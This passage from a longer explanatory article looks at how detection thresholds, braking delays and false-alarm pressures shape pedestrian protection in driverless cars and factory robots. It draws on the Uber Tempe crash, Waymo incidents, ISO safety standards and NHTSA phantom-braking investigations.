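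If it was, a lower threshold could have helped by making the system label her a pedestrian and keep that label. The system would then have kept her tracking history too, and could have predicted from her speed that she would cross. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped by braking at about 5 m/s², allowing for the limit on jerk. That braking was within Uber's limits, so action suppression would never have started.

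But lowering a threshold doesn't necessarily make a label stable. If the system assigned the label with the highest score, a lower threshold for "pedestrian" would have changed nothing while "vehicle" or "bicycle" scored higher. If it instead assigned "pedestrian" whenever that score passed some low value, the label would have switched to or from "pedestrian" each time the score crossed that value, and each switch would have erased her history again.

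It's also unclear whether the system could have given her the right label. In one passage, the NTSB says that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not predict that they would cross. If the first account is right, no threshold would have helped.

Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous sources at Uber who said the company had tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Their claim fits what NTSB later found about objects labelled "other", but NTSB describes a rule about their predicted paths rather than a sensitivity setting. If Uber did reduce the sensitivity as well, raising it again might have helped while Herzberg was labelled "other".

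Keeping her tracking history would have been a more direct remedy, because her successive positions showed her crossing the road however the system classified her. Uber made this change after the crash. It also enabled the system to predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact, and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It brought back the second operator and installed a camera that raised an alert when the driver's-seat operator looked away for several seconds.

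Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber had changed many things at once, so the test doesn't show which change mattered. Uber also ran the test itself and already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

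Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression. That is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because by then the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, while Uber had introduced the delay for cars that drove at up to 45 mph in several cities.

### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and quickly crossed between that car and the one in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries.

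*Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, a report on a car-complaints site, quotes Waymo as saying that its system "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge. Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds, in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

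If these figures are right and the car braked at 8 m/s², it began braking about 3 metres before the impact. Waiting 0.2 seconds for two more frames would have used up half of that distance and raised the impact speed from 6 mph to about 12 or 13 mph. Waymo's claimed advantage over a human driver amounts to braking about a quarter of a second earlier, so a rule that waited slightly longer to rule out false alarms could have cancelled most of it.

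Waymo supplied the speeds and the comparison with a human driver. Investigators have not yet confirmed its account of the detection, and NTSB has not determined the probable cause. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Investigators could therefore conclude that the car should have been travelling more slowly before any child came into view, and no setting in the detector or the later filters would have made it do so.

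A near miss in San Francisco is harder to interpret. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of a two-year-old who had fallen on a crosswalk. Her father says it nearly ran her over, while Waymo says it would not have hit her. The stopping distance can't settle the dispute, because a car that detected her early and stopped smoothly could end up 4 metres away, and so could one that lost track of her when she fell and then braked hard. The car's record of labels and braking commands would show which happened.

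Tracking software also needs a rule for how long to keep an object in memory after the sensors lose sight of it. In late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat that, according to the Los Angeles Times, had been under the stopped car for several seconds before the car pulled away. The newspaper doesn't say whether the car's sensors had detected the cat before it went underneath. If they had, a longer memory could have kept the car from moving, but a car that kept every hidden object in memory for too long would often fail to set off.

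In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a person made the final check before a car drove on. A Waymo had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents that the agency has been monitoring.

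A lower detection threshold could not have prevented the Austin incident, because the car had already stopped when an assistant wrongly cancelled the stop. In Tempe, the system held back its brakes so that a person could take over, but she wasn't watching. Stopping first is safer, but how well it protects people depends on how reliably the assistant answers. Waymo could measure that reliability by having a second person review recordings of the stops that its assistants cancel.

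The wrong answer in January doesn't explain every school-bus incident. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after more reports that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 vehicles.

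## Acting before the robot is sure

Each check a robot makes to be surer that something is a person uses up distance it could have used to slow down. The robot can avoid part of this problem by taking a mild precaution early, or by keeping clear of anything in its way without identifying it.

### Slowing down as a middle option

Suppose a robot can continue, slow down or brake. The second and third columns below give invented costs for each action, and the last three give its expected cost when a shape has a 0.5%, 2% or 5% chance of being a person.

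| Action | Cost if nobody is there | Cost if a person is there | At 0.5% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Slow | 1 | 200 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Brake | 20 | 0 | 19.9 | 19.6 | 19.0 |

At probability p, the expected loss is 1,000p for continuing, 1 + 199p for slowing, and 20 − 20p for braking. Slowing therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.12% and 8.7%. If the robot could only continue or brake, the threshold for braking would be about 2%.

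The middle option helps most near that single threshold, where it cuts the expected cost from about 20 to 5. A half-hidden worker given a 1% probability of being human gets some protection instead of none, and a signpost given 5% no longer causes a hard stop. But a real person given 5% now meets a slow robot instead of a stopped one. With these costs, slowing would still be the best choice at 2% if it prevented only about 7% of the harm, because a needless slowdown has a twentieth of the cost of a needless stop. NHTSA's Tesla findings suggest that needless slowing is also much less harmful than needless stopping on real roads, at least when a driver can override it.

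The calculation also leaves out the chance to look again. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing to 30 km/h therefore gives the detector more images of the shape before the last point at which the car can stop.

This works only when the robot has enough distance. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) simulates a car that approaches a pedestrian at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h). The car brakes gently, at 4 m/s², if the pedestrian is between 67.6 and 41.1 metres away, and at 7 m/s² if they are any closer. Without braking, it would cross the gentle-braking range in 1.2 seconds. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, only hard braking can help, so the robot must again choose between two actions.

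A car can also slow down before its detector produces a box. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) models a driver approaching a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The driver slows enough to be able to stop without harsh braking, then speeds up once the view behind the bus is clear. No detection threshold could have this effect, because the detector gives a hidden person no score. Such caution might have helped in the Santa Monica crash.

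Planning software can postpone the choice between braking and continuing. In *Decision-theoretic MPC*, Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023) consider how a car should drive when it is uncertain whether another vehicle exists. Their planner works out one path for each case, but both paths share the same first stretch. It weights the two manoeuvres, so the shared stretch is a compromise that leans towards the preferred one. The car drives part of that stretch, takes new readings and plans again. In test drives and simulations, this gave a more comfortable ride than committing to one manoeuvre.

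The planner must also keep full braking available as a fallback, with a margin for uncertainty. At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², the braking distance is about 12 metres. If the speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s and the braking 1 m/s², the formula that Taş and colleagues use gives the distance a standard deviation of about 1.6 metres. The car needs a reserve of several metres to make stopping in time reasonably certain.

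Planning for every possibility gets harder as the number of uncertain objects grows. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) plans a path for each combination of real and false obstacles, so two obstacles require four paths and ten would require 1,024. Its simulated car meets 900 possible obstacles in 30 minutes, but each one is either confirmed or disappears once the car is close enough. With a real detector, the uncertainty may remain even at close range.

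### Thresholds that depend on the planned path

A shape detected with a confidence of 0.3 deserves more caution in the middle of the lane than on the far pavement. Ceccarelli and Montecchi account for this with the criticality score described earlier, a weighted sum of terms for distance, collision course and time to collision. Each term drops to zero beyond a set limit, such as 30 metres for distance. An engineer could then set a confidence threshold of, say, 0.5 for objects with low criticality and 0.1 for those with high criticality.

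Keeping every critical box, as described earlier, made the planned paths slightly worse on average. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also tried the opposite, discarding boxes that had passed the confidence threshold but mattered little to the car. The average difference from the ideal path fell from 79.0 to 43.8 with the detector REG, but barely changed with FCOS3D, from 4.10 to 4.08. They chose the best thresholds using the same ten recordings on which they report results, which biases the results in the method's favor. The gain also came from removing boxes, so it isn't evidence that the car would protect more people.

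A criticality score depends on accurate estimates of position and speed. In Tempe, Uber's system misjudged Elaine Herzberg's movement until 1.5 seconds before impact. Until then, the parts of the score for collision course and time to collision would probably have been low, so only distance could have raised it. A safer rule would use the low threshold for anything within stopping distance, whatever its predicted path.

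*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the planner to decide where the car should look again. The method places hypothetical objects in the scene, checks where one would change the plan, and runs a second detector on those parts of the image. In one example, the first detector missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and the planner kept its speed. The second detector found the parked car, and the planner slowed down. In another example, the planner was about to brake hard for one oversized box around several distant vehicles. The second detector replaced it with separate boxes, which made the braking unnecessary. This is a better use of criticality than a lower threshold alone because the extra information can correct both kinds of error, but these examples don't show how often it does.

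### An independent check for obstacles

The monitor that Buerkle and colleagues added to their lidar detector finds obstacles without having to recognise them. It arranges the lidar points as an image and follows the road surface upwards from the lowest row, treating slopes of up to 5° as road and ignoring anything high enough for the car to pass under. Points that stand clearly above the road get a high obstacle score, and the monitor always keeps those that score above 0.9. For doubtful points it also uses two neural networks, one for lidar and one for camera images, which can add obstacles but never remove a clear one.

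| Detector threshold | Missed, detector alone | Missed, with monitor | False alarms, detector alone | False alarms, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |

With the monitor, the detector's threshold did not affect the number of misses. The four objects still missed were all heavily hidden behind another vehicle that the monitor did find. In this test, the best setting for the combined system was therefore the highest threshold, which would have been the most dangerous setting for the detector alone. That holds only for a rule such as "don't hit anything", because the monitor can't tell a pedestrian from a parked car.

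The monitor also has its own thresholds. When Buerkle and colleagues used only its height check, the default setting missed 15 objects and gave 41 false alarms, while a more sensitive setting missed 4 and gave 539 false alarms. Overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray from wet roads caused false alarms. A person lying on the road is much lower than a truck, so the choice of setting could matter most for detecting them.

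### Zones that react to anything

Many factory robots don't try to recognise people, and respond to a worker's leg as they would to a dropped box. A safety laser scanner, usually mounted close to the floor, sweeps a beam across the area around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers define a protective field near the robot and a larger warning field around it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) describes cells where the robot runs at full speed when both fields are clear, slows as something comes closer, and stops when it enters the protective field. This method is called speed and separation monitoring.

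The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a walking person can reach it. Bajrami and colleagues give its minimum radius as

R = v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

where v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time of the scanner, controller and brakes, a is the robot's deceleration, and w is the person's walking speed, which the standard ISO 13855 sets at 1.6 m/s. C allows for measurement error and for how far someone can reach into the field before the scanner detects them. Take a robot with v = 1 m/s, t = 0.2 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and C = 0.2 metres:

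R = 0.20 + 1.12 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.77 metres

At half the speed, the radius shrinks to 1.08 metres. The formula contains no confidence score because it assumes a worst-case approach speed, whatever the object is. That assumed speed can still be too low. Someone running at 3 m/s would require a field almost a metre larger.

*Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) describes a cheaper sensor that does a similar job. A camera and a rotating sheet of laser light create a virtual curtain that fits closely around the robot and moves with it. The robot stops if anything crosses the curtain. The hardware costs $1,000 to $2,000, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for traditional laser systems.

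### What needless stops cost

A larger field lets the robot move faster, but more people walk through it on their way to somewhere else, and each one stops the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked around a cell over several shifts, then replayed those paths against different field sizes. For each size, they calculated

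lost time = cost per stop × stop rate + cost of running slowly × (1 − permitted speed ÷ normal speed)

and recommended the size with the lowest total. In one cell, this reduced the required distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the invented robot above, the same change would lower the permitted speed by about 22%, so a smaller field pays off only if it avoids many stops.

Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two factory cells in the trial. Bajrami and colleagues call the result indicative because there were only two cells, and they don't separate the effect of fewer stops from other changes. They also cite a laboratory method that cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones by continuously adjusting the zones to the robot's movement. That figure is based on idealised perception, so it is closer to an upper limit on the time lost to fixed zones than to a forecast for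 a real factory.

In the factory trial, the laser scanner still provided the protection, and the camera had no part in stopping the robot. A safety engineer also reviewed each recommendation. An error by the camera could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't disable the protection. The two companies would not have allowed the installation without these safeguards. This seems a sensible use for a detector whose miss rate nobody can yet prove.

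Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame many needless halts on the assumption that people move at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person will come while the robot is stopping. In tests with a real arm, the better of their two versions kept the robot working without large detours. But such a controller needs a sensor that tracks people reliably, which brings back part of the detection problem that a scanner avoids.

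### What the robot and sensor standards require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes much of an earlier specification on people and robots working together, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). It treats speed and separation monitoring as one of the robot's safety functions, and adds functions that limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. The size of a protective field depends on both of these limits. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application.

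The new edition sets a required performance level, from a to e, for safety functions. The level grades how unlikely a function is to fail dangerously in any given hour. Most robots need level d. Level b is enough for a robot whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kg and which stays within 50 newtons of force and 250 mm/s. The calculation counts equipment faults, so it leaves out cases where a working camera fails to detect a crouching worker.

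Separate standards test whether a sensor can detect a person. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the test objects, mostly plain cylinders and cones. For laser scanners, IEC 61496-3 requires a black covering that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, as well as white and highly reflective coverings. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, uses one dark cylinder for a standing person and another for someone lying down. These standards define a person by size and reflectivity and require the sensor to detect everything that meets the definition, without setting a confidence threshold.

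That approach suits a scanner better than a camera with a neural network, which may find every cylinder and still miss a man in a patterned coat. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, issued a technical specification, TS 62998-1, for sensors without an adequate standard of their own (IEC, 2019). It is preparing a full standard to replace the specification. IEC approved the draft for its final stage in May 2026, and the next step is due in February 2027.

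### Robots in public and robots that walk

Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the industrial standards mostly assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. ISO 10218 also excludes service robots meant to interact with the public. A panel that included safety experts therefore made its own test objects for a litter-collecting robot in a park, including a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected them in most cases but missed the grill leg in one test. The camera was also not certified for safety, so the robot's certified protection against collisions was its bumper, which reacts only on contact.

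Humanoids pose a different problem because cutting the power makes them fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a partly enclosed cell at Siemens, with a light curtain across the open side. With an ordinary machine, the safety controller would cut the power when a beam was broken, and Siemens' reference design for this type of emergency stop has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. With the humanoid, the controller can only send a stop command to the robot's balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails. Ding and colleagues know of no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids.

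The humanoid also takes longer to stop, because it may have to finish a step first. Ding and colleagues use a simpler formula from ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

K is again 1.6 m/s, and they put the total stopping time T at about 1.1 seconds. A person could walk 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the robot's 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. The 1.1 seconds seems to assume that the radio link works normally. If the link takes the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the robot stops automatically, the published delays add up to about 1.27 seconds, in which a person could walk 2.0 metres. In 12 trials in which Ding and colleagues cut the connection, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The distance must be larger still if the robot is walking towards the person. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, notes that the revised European edition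 of ISO 13855 has a new formula, so these calculations are useful for understanding the principle but not for showing compliance.

### Presuming that an unknown object is human

A robot can presume that an object it can't identify is human until it has enough evidence that it is something else. If the detector's probabilities are calibrated and cover every possibility, this presumption is equivalent to a low detection threshold. Requiring 99% certainty that an object is not a person is the same as acting on a 1% chance that it is. The presumption does more than a low threshold when a sensor registers an object but the detector draws no box around it, or when the object fits none of the detector's categories.

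In Tempe, Uber's system mostly ignored objects it had labelled "other". If it had instead presumed they were human until shown otherwise, the car would have had to allow for a person walking into its lane from 5.2 seconds before impact. But the label soon changed back to "vehicle", so a rule that accepted any single label as proof that the object wasn't human would have dropped the protection again. The presumption therefore needs a stricter standard of proof, such as the same label with a high score for a full second.

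In the factory hall described at the start, where an arm stops for people but not for transport carts, the presumption would let the arm carry on only if it had positively identified a cart. It would stop for everything else. Carts are probably easier to detect than people, because a factory can put markers on its carts, while workers crouch, carry things and change their clothes. The dangerous error would then be overlooking a worker who stands beside a marked cart.

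On the road, the presumption would cause many needless stops. In the earlier example with 100 people among a million shapes, a car that could positively identify 99% of the harmless shapes would still treat about 10,000 of them as human. Some of those stops could last a long time, because a torn rubbish bag doesn't move on as a pedestrian usually does. A driverless car that waits for it to leave blocks the lane for everyone behind, including ambulances. In a factory, a box left in a robot's protective field can hold up a production line until someone removes it. People who lose time this way may start to bypass the guards.

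A robot can reduce these drawbacks if the presumption makes it slow down and keep its distance without always requiring a stop. A car could pass the bag at walking pace with a wide gap, as it would pass a person standing at the roadside. Where there is no room, it could ask a remote assistant, although in the Austin school-bus case an assistant wrongly cancelled a justified stop. The presumption doesn't help when the car has to choose between two dangers. If it can avoid a cyclist only by steering towards an unidentified object, treating both as human gives it no reason to prefer hitting the object, so it needs to compare how likely each is to be human.

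A robot that hands over tools, helps a patient out of bed or picks up parcels cannot keep its distance, and it may not have identified everything it touches. For such work, ISO 10218 includes power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot can push instead of how close it can come. The robot can then treat everything it touches as a possible person, but only if the job needs little force. The limit for the lightest class of robots is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object.

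Speed matters just as much. The panel that tested the park robot drove it into measuring devices at its normal 0.3 m/s to see how hard it would hit someone's leg. The panel also noted that the robot moved faster under remote control, and that the impact force then exceeded the acceptable limit.

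## How false alarms lead to weaker protective rules

A robot that takes precautions before it is sure it has detected a person will sometimes stop needlessly, and people notice. Passengers feel the jolt, drivers complain, and factory managers see the lost output. A missed detection usually goes unnoticed unless someone gets hurt, so designers learn far more about false alarms than about misses. If they act on what they learn, they will tend to raise the detection threshold, add a delay before braking or narrow the area in which a person counts as a hazard. These changes weaken the protection even though the written rule, "brake for pedestrians", stays the same.

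### Why designers rarely hear about misses

Suppose a car with driver assistance fails to detect a man on a crosswalk, but the driver sees him and brakes. She has no reason to wonder what the car would have done, and the man doesn't know the car was supposed to detect him. If the same car is going 70 mph and brakes for the shadow of a bridge, she notices at once and may tell the dealer, the regulator and other owners.

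This can change the threshold a great deal even if the designers care about pedestrians. Let λ again be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The right threshold minimises λ × misses + false alarms. But a team that relies on reports sees only a share r of the misses and a share s of the false alarms, so it minimises

λ × r × misses + s × false alarms

A team that sets the threshold from reported errors acts as if a miss were λ × r/s times as bad as a false alarm, where λ is the actual ratio, r is the share of misses that people report, and s is the share of false alarms they report. If λ is 1,000, and people report one in 20 false alarms but only one in 2,000 misses, the effective ratio is 10. With calibrated scores, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to 9.1%. The team could correct for this if it knew r, but to find r it would have to count the misses that nobody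 reported.

Crashes don't correct the imbalance quickly either. Suppose a fleet hits an average of four pedestrians a year. The company raises the threshold and sees fewer false alarms within days, but the true average rises to six pedestrians a year. Even at the old threshold, the fleet would have hit six or more in about one year out of five by chance, so a single bad year proves little.

### How complaints reach the software

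A comfort target has the same bias as complaints. In the earlier example, a car made 10,098 stops, 99 of them for people. A team told to halve the number of hard stops can do so by raising the threshold, and nearly all the stops this removes will be false. A few will be stops for real people, but they count toward the target too, so the comfort figure improves even when the car misses a pedestrian who then jumps clear.

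Complaints about false braking don't always lead to changes. In the Honda investigation described earlier, NHTSA noted that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. The Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reports that a jury cleared the company in a class action that had lasted eight years. Still, few companies would want to spend eight years fighting such a lawsuit, and no comparable group of customers sues when the car fails to detect a pedestrian but the driver avoids hitting them.

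When a manufacturer responds to false alarms, it can update the software on a whole fleet within weeks, and the update need not change the detection threshold. Uber, for example, responded by suppressing action for one second and left the detector unchanged.

### The Tesla investigation

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening document, counts 354 complaints in nine months and estimates that the investigation covers 416,000 cars. Later production brought the total to about 695,000. Owners said their cars braked without warning at highway speeds, often several times on one trip. One owner, quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*, described almost losing control when the car slowed from 80 to 69 mph in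 less than a second, a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², or more than half of full braking.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected slowing. An underlying cause may have been its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras together to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched that switch.

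| Date | Complaints NHTSA had received | Stage of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | Not yet open |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 (314 in the closing report) | Opened |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | First request for data from Tesla |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | Closed |

New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA dated its closing report 29 June 2026, and Reuters reported the closure on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had identified no crashes and found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. It judged the demonstrated hazard to drivers low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

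The 2022 updates may not explain the whole decline in complaints. Based on the closing report's figures, about 32 complaints a week arrived in early 2022 before the investigation opened, and about 40 a week arrived over the next 11 weeks, while Tesla was releasing the updates. Some of these probably described older events, from owners who had just heard about the investigation. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around public events, including a 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so fading publicity could have contributed to the later decline.

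Owners may also have got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. A better measure would be false slowdowns per mile driven with the system on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage in 2022, but the closing report doesn't give this rate.

Public complaints to NHTSA about false alarms showed only a small fraction of the problem. The agency's closing report lists 25,731 incidents from Tesla's files, about 22 for every complaint it received directly.

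The Tesla case is weak evidence that complaints make cars less protective of people. The braking occurred in cruise control and more advanced driver assistance, which NHTSA distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. The emergency brake monitors for hazards even when those features are off. Many complaints described sunny highways with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead, so most of the events were probably not mistaken detections of people. Tesla could have made cruise control less prone to false braking without changing how the emergency brake responds to pedestrians. But NHTSA does not say whether the two functions share a detector, and if they do, an update to one could affect the other.

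### Did anyone count the misses?

NHTSA began with a broader view of the problem. In its first request to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) defined the alleged defect by five symptoms, including missed emergency braking. It also asked how Tesla tested on small bodies, such as infants and animals, and what conditions activate the emergency brake. A large rise in misses might have shown up in Tesla's answers.

Two years later, the definition in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) no longer included missed braking. It listed only false warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and excessive or unrequested braking. This is understandable, since the complaints that had prompted the investigation were about unwanted braking. But the closing report gives no miss rate from before or after the updates, so it doesn't show whether the software became better at recognising shadows or just less likely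 to brake for anything.

Counting complaints about missed braking would not have settled the matter. Reviewing recorded clips would be more useful. In the 2024 request, NHTSA asked for the speed and deceleration in 148 clips that an earlier review had judged to be false slowdowns. Tesla could draw a similar sample of clips in which the driver braked hard for a pedestrian and check whether the car had detected that person in time. This sample would leave out people whom both the driver and the car missed, but it would include many cases that never lead to a complaint.

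### Trucks and driverless cars

False braking in trucks has a worse record. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into emergency braking in Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints, none of which mentioned a crash. By October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), it had 347 reports covering an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Twenty-four of the reports involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Only three of the crash reports had come to NHTSA directly, and the other 21 were in files it later obtained from the manufacturer, Daimler Trucks North America.

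Daimler says nearly all the false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. Even if that is true, the rest could still be a serious problem. There is one crash report for roughly every 10,400 trucks, compared with one for every 64,000 cars in the Honda investigation, which covers nearly 3 million vehicles according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. Trucks cover many more miles a year than family cars, and fleet operators probably record crashes more reliably, so the gap in risk per mile is likely to be smaller. It is also unclear whether false braking caused a death, because NHTSA's table lists one incident with a fatality but gives the number of deaths as zero, and the report doesn't describe the part the braking played.

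NHTSA compared four braking systems on these trucks. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while a rival system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models. The claim rate alone doesn't show whether OnGuard is better at telling obstacles from harmless objects or just waits for stronger evidence before it brakes, in which case it would miss more real obstacles.

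Manufacturers can repair the cause of some false alarms. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in late 2026. Their software failed to save the radar's settings and reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left, so slow or stationary objects in the left lane could appear to be in the truck's path. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault, and it knew of eight reports and no injuries. Correcting the radar's position should remove these false alarms without adding misses. It may also prevent some misses, because a system that misplaces objects can overlook one in its own lane. Raising the detection threshold would have reduced complaints without correcting the radar's position.

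Cruise also recalled its driverless cars over the hard braking described earlier. Land Line reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, also found phantom braking in driverless cars and is especially worried about trucks. False alarms and misses both matter more when there is no driver to correct them. But the operator of a driverless fleet can record encounters with pedestrians and check the recordings for misses without waiting for complaints.

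Recalls for false braking can also affect the law, because opponents of mandatory emergency braking in trucks cite them as evidence that the technology isn't ready.

### How drivers respond to false alarms

Drivers can themselves weaken a warning system's protection by ignoring its warnings or switching it off. But their trust doesn't seem to fall in proportion to the number of false alarms. For *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, Large, Harvey and colleagues had 24 experienced drivers make 12 five-minute trips in a University of Nottingham simulator, along a busy high street at about 25 mph. On each trip, five pedestrians approached the kerb as if to cross. The car warned of all five on eight of the trips, with a sound and sometimes also a symbol on the windscreen, and gave no warnings on the other four.

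Large and colleagues gave warnings 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds before a possible collision. They had fewer pedestrians cross after earlier warnings because it is harder to predict further ahead what a pedestrian will do. One in five warnings was false at 2 seconds, and four in five were false at 5 seconds.

Drivers trusted the system most at the 3-second and 4-second settings, where 40% and 60% of the warnings were false. They trusted it significantly less at 2 seconds, the setting with the fewest false alarms, probably because a warning that late is of little use. Trust also fell between 4 and 5 seconds. Annoyance did not differ significantly between the four settings.

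When warned 5 seconds ahead, drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator about 46 metres from the pedestrian on average, compared with 17 metres when warned 2 seconds ahead. They stopped 18.0 metres away instead of 6.2. Some drivers may still have ignored the earliest warnings and relied on their own judgement.

These results suggest that reducing false alarms by warning later can lower trust instead of raising it, but they don't show that people will accept phantom braking. Every false alarm in the simulator involved a real pedestrian who had walked up to the kerb, so the driver could see the reason for it, which isn't the case when a car brakes for a shadow. The system also only warned the driver and never braked, and a few five-minute trips can't show how people would react after a year of false alarms. Because the timing and the share of false alarms changed together, the experiment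 can't separate their effects.

Large and colleagues mention a proposal to let drivers adjust the sensitivity of a safety system instead of switching it off. That is better than losing the protection, but it lets the driver, who is bothered by false alarms, set the threshold without any say from the pedestrian, who would be harmed by misses. A manufacturer could limit this by letting drivers change the volume or timing of warnings but not the point at which the car brakes for a person.

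### When a higher threshold protects more people

Raising the threshold may protect pedestrians better, because drivers who get fewer false alarms are less likely to switch the system off. Suppose an emergency brake with a low threshold prevents 90% of a certain kind of collision when it is on, but only 60% of drivers leave it on. It then prevents 54% of those collisions overall. If a higher threshold prevented only 80% but 85% of drivers left the brake on, it would prevent 68% overall.

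Write d for the share of collisions the system prevents when it is on, and k for the share of drivers who keep it on. Raising the threshold helps when

k after ÷ k before > d before ÷ d after

In the example, the right-hand side is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, so the share of drivers who keep the system on must rise from 60% to more than 67.5%. If it rises only to 65%, the higher threshold prevents 52% of the collisions, down from 54% at the lower threshold. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer can measure k directly if its cars record when drivers turn the system off. A company that argues for a higher threshold on these grounds should be able to report k. It also needs to measure d, which again raises the problem of counting misses.

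The formula assumes that drivers who switch the system off are as likely to hit someone as those who leave it on. If the ones who switch it off drive more aggressively, getting them to leave it on is worth more than the formula suggests.

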